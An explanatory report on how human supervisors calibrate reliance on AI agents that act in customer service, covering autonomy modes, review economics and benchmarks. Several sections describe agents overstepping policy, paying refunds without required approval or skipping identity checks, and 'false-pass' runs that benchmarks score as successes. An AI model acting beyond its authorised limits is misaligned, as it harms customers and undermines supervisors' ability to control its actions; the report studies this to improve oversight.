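# Calibrated reliance on AI agents that act in organizational service work

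## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising?

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks by calling other software. It is built around a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In customer service, an agent can look up an order, issue a refund, change a booking or close a complaint. Earlier customer service systems mostly answered questions or drafted replies that an employee could send or discard. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes the change as a move from communicating to executing.

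When an AI system acts instead of advising, the job of the employee working with it changes. That employee has to decide what the agent may do, watch it, stop it when it goes wrong and fix the problems it leaves. "Supervisor" here means the employee who does this, whatever their job title. Supervisors do this well if they let the agent's good work through and stop its bad work. This is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as the quality of its work justifies.

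Only a minority of organizations still use agents in service work. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 per cent. IDM's breakdown, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, shows that 9 per cent of all respondents were scaling agents in service operations. That category is wider than customer service, and the figure leaves out firms that are only experimenting or running pilots, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude.

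### How a service agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To change anything, it needs tools, which are small programs that look something up or alter a record. The company gives the model a description of each tool, the company's written policy and the conversation with the customer so far. The model then produces either a message to the customer or a request to run one tool, with details such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce its next step. This repeats until the agent closes the ticket or hands it to a person. The trace is the record of these steps, including the tool calls, their results and any reasons the model wrote down. A supervisor who wasn't watching has little else to use when reviewing what the agent did.

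An agent's steps differ greatly in what they can damage. Chen and colleagues sort them into messages, read-only lookups and "backend writes", meaning changes to the firm's own records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of an invented shop and an invented airline. The shop's agent has fifteen tools. Seven change records, such as those that cancel an order, return items or change an address. Six look things up, one does arithmetic and one passes the customer to a human.

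The shop also has a policy, which requires the agent to find the customer's account by e-mail address, or by name and postcode, before it does anything else, even if the customer offers a user number. Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. Software enforces some rules. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not yet arrived. Other rules exist only as text. The airline's policy forbids changes to the cheapest class of ticket, but the tool that changes flights does not check the class, so only the model's reading of the policy prevents a forbidden change.

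Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a £60 kettle has arrived damaged. The shop's policy requires an identity check and allows refunds of up to £50 without a manager's approval. The shop's AI agent can look up records, and it can also classify the ticket, issue a refund, send an email and close the ticket. If it does the job properly, it checks who the customer is, finds the order, labels the ticket as damaged goods and stops, because £60 is over the limit. Once a manager agrees, it pays the refund, writes to the customer and closes the ticket.

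The agent could get this wrong in many ways. It might pay the £60. It might pay £50 and close the ticket, which leaves the customer £10 short, or pay £30 twice, with each payment under the limit. Or it might skip the identity check and do everything else correctly.

### The same kettle in three autonomy modes

The company chooses how much of this the agent does by itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow, simple task. Automation researchers have long graded autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment.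 Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. For refunds, three modes cover most cases.

When the agent only advises, it reads the ticket and shows the supervisor a recommendation to refund £60 for damaged goods, subject to a manager's approval, with a draft e-mail underneath. It doesn't change any records. The supervisor can edit or ignore any of this, because the supervisor pays the refund and sends the e-mail. If the recommendation leaves out the manager's approval, the mistake has no effect unless the supervisor misses it and pays the refund anyway.

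In the second mode, the agent looks things up without asking but needs approval before it changes anything. The supervisor gets a prompt, such as "Refund £60 to the original card: allow or refuse?", and can approve it, refuse it, correct the amount or escalate the case. Once the supervisor approves, the agent sends the refund. A prompt this short doesn't show whether the agent checked the customer's identity, so a supervisor who wants to know has to open the trace. If a rule requires a manager's approval, the prompt has to reach someone with that authority, because an ordinary employee's click does not satisfy the rule.

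Programmers already use agents that need approval for some actions but not others. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes the company's coding agent, which can read files freely but must ask before it modifies code or systems. Users can grant it standing permission for routine tasks. A shop could similarly let its agent classify tickets without asking but require a person to approve every refund. An organization can therefore set autonomy for each action as well as for the agent as a whole. Feng and colleagues place the approver role one level below full autonomy, and they list as an open problem how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests.

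In the third mode, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. It classifies the ticket, issues a refund, e-mails the customer and closes the ticket. The supervisor then finds a log entry recording the closed ticket and the £60 refund. By then the customer has the e-mail. The supervisor can no longer prevent any of these actions, but can reopen the ticket, correct the label, try to recover the payment and write to the customer again.

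Feng and colleagues' observer has even fewer tools, only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. Human overseers in real service operations tend to have more. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one such arrangement in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. An agent talked to customers and worked through standard problems by itself. A designated employee could follow each of these chats on a dedicated interface and take it over at any point. Monitoring software also escalated chats to that employee when they looked likely to fail. The same employees kept handling other customers' chats themselves. Fewer than 10 per cent of all chats were standard enough for the agent.

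### What an action adds to a mistake

Bad advice does no harm until a person uses it, so someone always has a chance to check it first. This safeguard is weak, since an employee in a hurry can copy a recommendation without reading it. But when an AI system acts, its error can take effect without anyone having had a chance to check it. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a wrong refund, cancellation or booking instead of a wrong answer.

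Some of these errors are hard to undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 sampled tool calls, made by customers' agents using the company's models, appeared irreversible. The share in service work is presumably a good deal higher, because Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an e-mail to a customer, which a service agent may send many times an hour. Customer service made up no more than a few per cent of the sample, while nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The figure is also uncertain because a model classified each call without seeing its context.

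Some actions are also harder to reverse than others. In the kettle case, a wrong label takes a second to fix. Correcting a wrong refund may mean asking a customer to give money back, and nobody can unsend the e-mail that promised the refund. A wrong action can also prevent the right one. For example, if a customer of the τ-bench shop wants to cancel a pending order and the agent changes its items instead, the agent can no longer modify or cancel that order.

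Unlike a suggestion, which can be judged on its merits alone, an action can be correct and still be one the agent wasn't allowed to take. Suppose a customer is owed £60 and the agent pays it without the manager's approval that policy requires. The customer's balance is correct, but the agent has broken the policy. The same is true if the agent skips an identity check and the customer happens to be genuine. A run that reaches the right result but breaks a required procedure is a false-pass.

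False passes are easy to miss, as τ-bench's scoring shows. It compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the database as it should be, and checks that the customer got the necessary information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore issue a return without the customer's explicit yes, against the policy, and still get full marks. Similarly, a supervisor who reads only "£60 refunded" in a log sees an outcome that looks right but not the missing check, which shows up only in the trace.

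### Delegate, monitor, intervene, recover

In *Calibrating Human Control in Agentic AI*, Haq and Chiu (2026) list four things people must do once an AI system acts in service work under company policy: delegate, monitor, intervene and recover. The short conference paper presents a theory and a plan for an experiment on sorting support tickets, but no results yet. The list still fits the kettle case well.

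Delegating means giving the agent authority, including some discretion over how to do the job. In the shop, somebody decides whether the agent may issue refunds, up to what amount and in which mode. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) distinguish handing over a whole task from taking advice, because the system may also plan the work and carry it out. They asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of agents in everyday life and work. In their written answers, people often wanted the agent to do much of the task while a human stayed involved or kept the final say. The respondents judged imagined scenarios without a queue of customers to serve, so their preferences may not carry over to a service desk.

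Monitoring means reading prompts, logs and traces, or following a live chat, and noticing problems such as a refund over the limit. Intervening means acting while there is still time, by refusing the refund, correcting the amount or taking over the conversation. Recovery starts when it is too late to intervene. It covers the records, the money and the customer, who may already have received one e-mail promising £60 and another withdrawing it.

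The autonomy mode determines which of these jobs matters most. When an agent only suggests, the supervisor has little need to repair the agent's own actions, since nothing happens without the supervisor, but also saves the least work. When the agent needs approval, the supervisor mainly intervenes, by deciding on each action before it happens. When the agent acts and reports, the supervisor no longer approves each action but has to monitor the agent and occasionally repair what it did. Some programmers choose monitoring over approval. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent were more likely to approve each action in advance, while experienced users more often let it run and interrupted when something looked wrong. Programmers who interrupt are usually dealing with a file on their own machine, whereas in service work the agent may already have sent money to a stranger.

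### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary of trust and reliance predates language models and comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and a supervisor relies on a service agent by letting its work stand.

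Trust in a system and reliance on it often go together, but not always. Lee and See note that people may trust an automated system and still not use it because they lack the time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a supervisor with forty tickets waiting may approve refunds proposed by an agent they have serious doubts about. Measuring reliance therefore requires observing what people do, not just asking how much they trust the agent.

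People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. At the service desk, overreliance means letting wrong work stand, such as the £60 refund that no manager saw, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing correct work, such as an identity check that the agent had done properly.

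These definitions apply equally well to an adviser and an agent, but what counts as reliance differs. A supervisor has to act to rely on a suggestion, even if that only means pressing "send", but can rely on an agent that acts and reports by doing nothing. A supervisor who has read the trace and found it sound leaves the refund alone, and so does one who never opened it. Both have relied on the agent to the same degree, and the shop's records may not distinguish them.

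## When is reliance calibrated, and how is it measured?

Each piece of an agent's work is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts it or rejects it. Work is right when the agent reached the correct result and followed the policy, so a false-pass counts as wrong. Accepting includes leaving an action in place after it has taken effect, and rejecting includes refusing, correcting or redoing the work.

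| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Agent wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong work that the supervisor accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct work that the supervisor rejects. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance: people agree with an AI system when it is correct and disagree when it is not. Both rates are zero when reliance meets this definition.

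Suppose an agent handles 100 refund tickets and gets 90 right, and three supervisors each review all 100.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance rate | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Cara | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

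Ana and Ben both accept 90 of 100 tickets, matching the agent's 90% accuracy. Ana rejects exactly the ten the agent got wrong, while Ben rejects one in ten of the right ones and one in ten of the wrong ones, as if at random. A manager who sees only acceptance rates can't tell them apart. Cara, who accepts every ticket, makes the right decision on 90, while Ben does so on only 82. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person who can't detect any pattern in an AI's errors does best to follow it every time, provided the AI is better than the person on average.

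Researchers often report figures that share the acceptance rate's weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but only thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so even the careful measurements are weak evidence about employees doing their own jobs.

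A single score that combines cases of right and wrong advice can also be misleading, because it rises whenever people follow more advice from a system that is usually right. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people measurably better at telling good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

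### Comparing a first answer with a final one

When a person accepts correct advice, the advice may have made no difference, because the person would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for two answers. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. They drop every case in which the first answer matched the advice, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

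- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the right answer.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 complaints before seeing the AI's labels, and the two disagree on 30. The AI is right in 20 of these, and the supervisor switches to the AI's label in 12, so relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. The supervisor is right in the other ten and keeps the original label in nine, so relative self-reliance is 90 per cent. This supervisor resists most of the AI's bad advice but also ignores a lot of its good advice.

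Schemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one only 30 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance), and those who started with a right answer kept it against wrong advice 72 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). In a second group, which saw the words that had most influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was 39 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely differed, at 69 per cent.

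Sometimes the two ratios move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but lower relative self-reliance than people without examples. Averaging the two ratios could have hidden both effects.

### Weighing mistakes by what they cost

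These ratios treat all mistakes alike. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the seriousness of following a wrong AI depends on how much more likely the person's own judgment was to be right than the AI's. They therefore measure reliance in terms of payoff.

They start with the reliance level, which is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then calculate two reference scores. The baseline is the score someone would get by always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. The benchmark is the score a perfectly rational decision-maker would get by seeing both recommendations and choosing between them case by case. The gap between these scores is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

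A person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Suppose the baseline is £80, the benchmark is £90, and a person who follows the AI in 70 per cent of disagreements earns £83. Suppose also that someone who followed it equally often, but in the best cases, would earn £89. The person's reliance loss is then £1, or 10 per cent of the £10 gap between baseline and benchmark, and the discrimination loss is £6, or 60 per cent. Telling this person to follow the AI more or less often would gain at most £1.

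Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led to overreliance in an experiment where people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all the avoidable loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

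### Why these measures suit advice better than action

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the reliance level can only be measured if the person answers before the AI does. People did so in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Raees and Papangelis also describe the whole field as assuming that the person makes the final decision.

Neither condition usually holds when an agent acts. A supervisor who works out each refund before looking at the agent's has done the work the shop wanted to hand over. If the agent issues the refund first and reports it afterwards, the refund may stand without any person having made a decision about it.

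An agent's steps also depend on its earlier ones. If the agent in the kettle case picks the wrong order at the start, every later step may follow correctly from that mistake and still be wrong. It isn't obvious whether to count this as one error or several. If the supervisor corrects the order, the agent will take different steps from then on, so the agent and the supervisor can no longer be compared on a fixed set of cases.

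He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, used a measure that needs no first answer. They had 248 people carry out everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, with a simulated personal assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. Participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome, once after it made its plan and again after it carried the plan out. They scored a point for trusting good work or distrusting bad work. Letting people edit the plan or approve each step did not improve these scores, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled participants. The measure separates planning from execution, which is useful for agents, but it records what people said about the work. It also adds both kinds of success together, so Cara would score 90 out of 100 by trusting everything.

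The overreliance and underreliance rates are easier to apply to agents that act. A shop needs to know only which work the supervisor let stand and which work was right. Somebody has to audit a sample that includes accepted work, because that is where the missed errors are. The sample also has to be large. If an agent is right 97 per cent of the time, 100 tickets will contain about three errors, and a single missed one moves the overreliance rate by a third. Finding 100 errors would mean auditing more than 3,300 tickets. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86 per cent accurate and avoided this problem by selecting reviews so that half its advice was wrong, but a shop can't choose its customers' tickets that way.

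### When a check pays for itself

Reviewing everything catches more errors, but it can cost more than the errors would have. For a single action, the comparison depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's action is right.
- *d* is the chance that a review catches an error, if there is one.
- *L* is the loss if an error goes through.
- *f* is the cost of fixing an error that the review catches.
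- *r* is the cost of the review.

If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a supervisor does, the shop pays *r* every time, plus *f* for each error caught and *L* for each one missed. The expected cost is then r + (1 − p) × [d × f + (1 − d) × L]. Subtracting this from the expected loss without review shows that review pays when

(1 − p) × d × (L − f) > r

The left side is the average saving from a review, before its cost. Suppose a shop's agent gets 97 per cent of refunds right, an error costs £80 if it goes through and £5 if someone catches it, and a review costs £1 of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor catches 60 per cent of errors, the average saving is 0.03 × 0.6 × £75 = £1.35 per review, and the shop would gain £350 by reviewing 1,000 refunds. If the supervisor catches only 30 per cent, the saving falls to about £0.68, and the shop would lose £325.

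The agent is the same in both cases, so how much of its work should go unchecked depends partly on who would check it. Review breaks even at a detection rate, *d*, of about 44 per cent, so the shop should measure *d* instead of assuming that review will help. Below that rate, letting all the refunds stand costs least, even though 3 per cent of them are wrong. The overreliance rate is then 100 per cent, so a low overreliance rate can't be the goal for every action. The shop might do better still by making reviews quicker or more effective, for instance by displaying the identity check next to the refund.

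The formula assumes that the supervisor never rejects correct work. If the supervisor wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct refunds, and each wrongful rejection costs £20 in extra work and annoyed customers, the average cost is 0.97 × 0.02 × £20, or about £0.39 per refund. That is more than the £0.35 left over in the better case, so review would cost more than it saves.

It also assumes that a caught error costs little to fix. This is reasonable if the supervisor reviews a refund before the agent sends it. If the review happens after the money has gone, *f* may be nearly as large as *L*, so that even a supervisor who catches every error saves almost nothing. The supervisor therefore has to review actions that are hard to undo before the agent takes them.

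The formula also treats each action separately, so it doesn't show how to space checks over a long task. It assumes that *p* and *d* are known. Because it counts only average costs, a firm that fears one very large loss should review more than the formula suggests. If the policy requires a manager's approval, the shop needs that approval regardless of the formula's result.

### Right on average, wrong by task

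An agent's overall accuracy can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose an agent with 97 per cent accuracy takes 1,000 actions: 900 address changes, of which it gets 99 per cent right, and 100 refunds, of which it gets 79 per cent right. The other figures are as before, and the supervisor still catches 60 per cent of errors in the actions they review. Reviewing an address change saves £0.45 on average, less than the £1 it costs, while reviewing a refund saves £9.45. A supervisor who goes by the overall accuracy will review everything and gain £350, but one who reviews only the refunds will gain £845. A supervisor who reviews nothing because the agent is right 97 per cent of the time will be correct about its overall accuracy but will let through 21 wrong refunds in every 100.

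People don't easily separate how reliable an AI is on one task from how reliable it is on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through three kinds of task with what appeared to be one AI system. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

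Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict, since doing well at one task is some evidence of general competence. But participants were also slow to correct their estimates, moving them after each answer only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would require given their starting beliefs.

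Those beliefs also affected delegation, as participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more of the work. A supervisor who has watched an agent handle hundreds of address changes may therefore overestimate how well it handles refunds. Unlike the participants, who learned the correct answer every time, the supervisor may never find out whether the agent was right if nobody audits the closed tickets.

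### Why trust and reliance come apart

A supervisor's trust in an agent is, roughly, a belief about *p*, but whether to check a particular action also depends on the other four quantities. A supervisor can therefore trust an agent highly and still check a £2,000 refund, or doubt it and sensibly leave a ticket label unchecked. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, also note that people may delegate to a system they trust less when they lack the expertise to do the work themselves.

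What people say in questionnaires about their reliance on AI only loosely predicts their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed them.

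Chiatti and colleagues measured trust and delegation together. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each saw an AI's answers to seven questions about short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with a similar task: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. When they rated their trust 3 or 4, they still chose to check or reject 79.3 per cent of the time. Only three of the 392 responses combined lower trust with full delegation.

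Trust still made a large difference. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. But willingness to delegate also grew over the seven tasks, while trust showed no such trend. Participants were stating how they would delegate a future task, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly.

People may also misreport how involved they are when working with AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company use a coding agent for a half-hour data analysis task. Participants had rated their usual involvement when working with AI on a scale from fully autonomous agent to full human involvement, and researchers then rated each session on the same scale. Of the twelve participants with less expertise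 in data science, seven had reported more involvement than the researchers saw, and none had reported less. One designer who had reported usually leading the work sent the agent only two prompts, the first containing the entire task description.

Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were also more confident in the finished work, but graders did not rate that work higher. The sample is small, and some participants may have behaved differently because the task was unfamiliar. Still, if a shop asks its supervisors how closely they check refunds, some will probably overstate it.

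### Recording what people hand over, check and reverse

Chiatti and colleagues conclude that researchers should record delegation as it happens instead of asking people about their intentions. In October 2026 they proposed an "enacted delegation trace", which records what the person does, unlike the agent's own trace. It has three parts. Scope is how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is to the result. Oversight is any checking the person does, such as opening the evidence, editing the agent's work or trying to verify it independently. Recovery is whether the person notices a problem, interrupts or reverses the agent's work and takes back control.

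Software would build this record from ordinary events, such as a person assigning part of a job, opening a result or returning to manual work. It would also log the time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is and how much seems to be at stake. Researchers could still ask people about trust, but only occasionally, to avoid interrupting the work.

In the kettle case, the record might show that a supervisor let the agent handle the whole ticket, opened its trace for eleven seconds, left the £60 refund unchanged, and reopened the ticket the next day when the missing approval was discovered. This record would distinguish the supervisor from one who never opened the trace, which the shop's ordinary records would not do.

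Chiatti and colleagues argue for reading the three parts together. Someone who hands over a lot of work but quickly catches and reverses a mistake may be supervising better than someone who hands over little and never checks it. The final outcome alone, such as "accepted" or "rejected", would not show this difference.

The proposal suits agents better than measures that need a first answer, because it follows a person through a sequence of steps. But nobody has built or validated it yet, and its designers plan to start with students answering questions about recorded lessons, a very different setting from a service desk. Software can record that a supervisor opened a trace for eleven seconds, but not whether the supervisor read the line about the missing approval. The record also covers only the person's conduct, so an organization would still have to audit the agent's work to calculate an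 overreliance rate.

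## How reliable are agents at work bound by policy?

Supervisors can match their reliance to an agent's performance only if somebody has measured that performance. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks and scoring rules. The best-known benchmarks for customer service are τ-bench, which uses an invented shop and airline, and its successors.

### How τ-bench and its successors work

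In a τ-bench task, a second language model plays the customer. It has instructions about what the customer wants and reveals this gradually during the conversation. The agent can't see the instructions, so it has to ask the customer.

Software checks the final database. It also searches the agent's messages for the information the customer needed (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent passes by refusing.

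τ²-bench (2025) added telecom support, where, as Chen and colleagues note, the customer can also take actions that affect the outcome. The agent has to talk the customer through those steps because it can't carry them out itself.

In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the original test by Yao and colleagues, released τ³-bench. It includes a fictional bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some of the tools it needs are described only in the documents. The score still depends on the final state of the database.

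### The newest scores

Agents have little room left to improve on the telecom test. The top score on the *τ²-Bench Telecom* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, is 99.1 per cent.

The banking test is much harder. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 per cent of tasks. When the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, it still completed only 40 per cent, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. By 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, at 51.3 per cent. The firm had dropped the test from its main index in September, so the page may lack some of the newest models.

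Its replacement, *AutomationBench*, covers a broader range of office work, with agents carrying out workflows across simulated business applications in customer support, finance, sales and other departments. The best models scored below 10 per cent when the test first appeared. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis ran a version with 657 unpublished tasks, in which an agent scores zero on a task if it breaks any guardrail. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent with partial credit for partly finished tasks, but it finished only 41.6 per cent of tasks completely and without a violation. Claude Fable 5.1 finished 32.1 per cent by the same standard. Artificial Analysis (2026) had found in July that agents completed about half as large a share of the objectives in finance tasks as in support and operations tasks.

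Agents are less reliable by voice than by text. In Sierra's tests from March 2026, text agents completed about 85 per cent of tasks if they reasoned before answering and about 54 per cent if they did not. Voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent on a clear line and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise, accents and interruptions. They often misheard a name or e-mail address, so they could not identify the customer or continue with the task.

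A service agent's accuracy can therefore range from about 25 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the work. None of these figures predicts how an agent will do on a particular shop's tickets. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate models, while firms can choose easy ones, as Taobao did by giving its agent only standard problems.

### Getting it right every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent that handles a request correctly today will do so tomorrow. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is p^k.

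Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds at another 80 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is 90 per cent. The chance of eight successes in a row is 1 for the easier task and 0.8^8, or about 0.17, for the harder one. The agent's pass^8 is the average of these, about 0.58.

Another agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time at each task. Its average is also 0.9, but its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. It would also be harder to supervise, because its mistakes could occur in either task, while a supervisor of the uneven agent could concentrate on one.

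Researchers don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then estimate pass^k for the task as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or about 0.62. With four runs per task, a task counts towards pass^4 only if all four succeed.

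A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. A shop can't do this with refunds, so pass@k doesn't suit that kind of work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. The conference version corrects an error in how the February preprint calculated consistency. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers, so the remaining variation came from technical causes such as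 server load.

One measure of consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An 80 per cent success rate scores only 0.36. An agent that always fails at a task is perfectly consistent, which is useful to know because the organization can stop giving it that task.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but consistency stayed low even in the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. This matters when a policy fixes the order, and it makes the trace of one good run a poor guide to the next. Some models also failed when a request was merely reworded, although most handled tool errors well.

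Predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved more. Newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, they also became better at telling their successes from their failures. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks and one agent set-up per benchmark, so the results for customer service are less certain than the number of models suggests. Stronger models have also appeared since then. But the finding gives supervisors a reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also steadier.

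### Right result, wrong procedure

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CXBENCH* to count the false passes that τ-bench misses. *CXBENCH* has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The researchers drew 53 rules from American regulations and company procedures, and linked each rule to evidence that should appear in the trace.

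In one example, a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment they did not authorise. The bank requires customers to confirm such reports in writing, so under a federal rule, Regulation E, it must tell them this during the call and give the address. Two agents each handle such a call and file the same dispute, but only one gives the notice. The bank's records are identical, but the other agent's customer doesn't know that they still have to write.

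Each run gets separate verdicts on its final records and its procedure. Software checks whether the records are right. Fixed rules check parts of the procedure such as the order of steps, and a language model acting as judge checks what the agent told the customer, for example whether it gave a required notice or made a promise it couldn't support. A run passes on procedure only if it passes both the fixed rules and the language model's check.

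The researchers ran seven models once on each task, for 840 runs in all. The agents reached the right result in 582 runs (69.3 per cent), but also followed the procedure in only 116 (13.8 per cent of all runs). The other 466 apparent successes, or four out of five, were false-passes because the agent had broken a rule. These made up 55.5 per cent of all runs.

| Model | Right result | Right result and procedure | False-pass |
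|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

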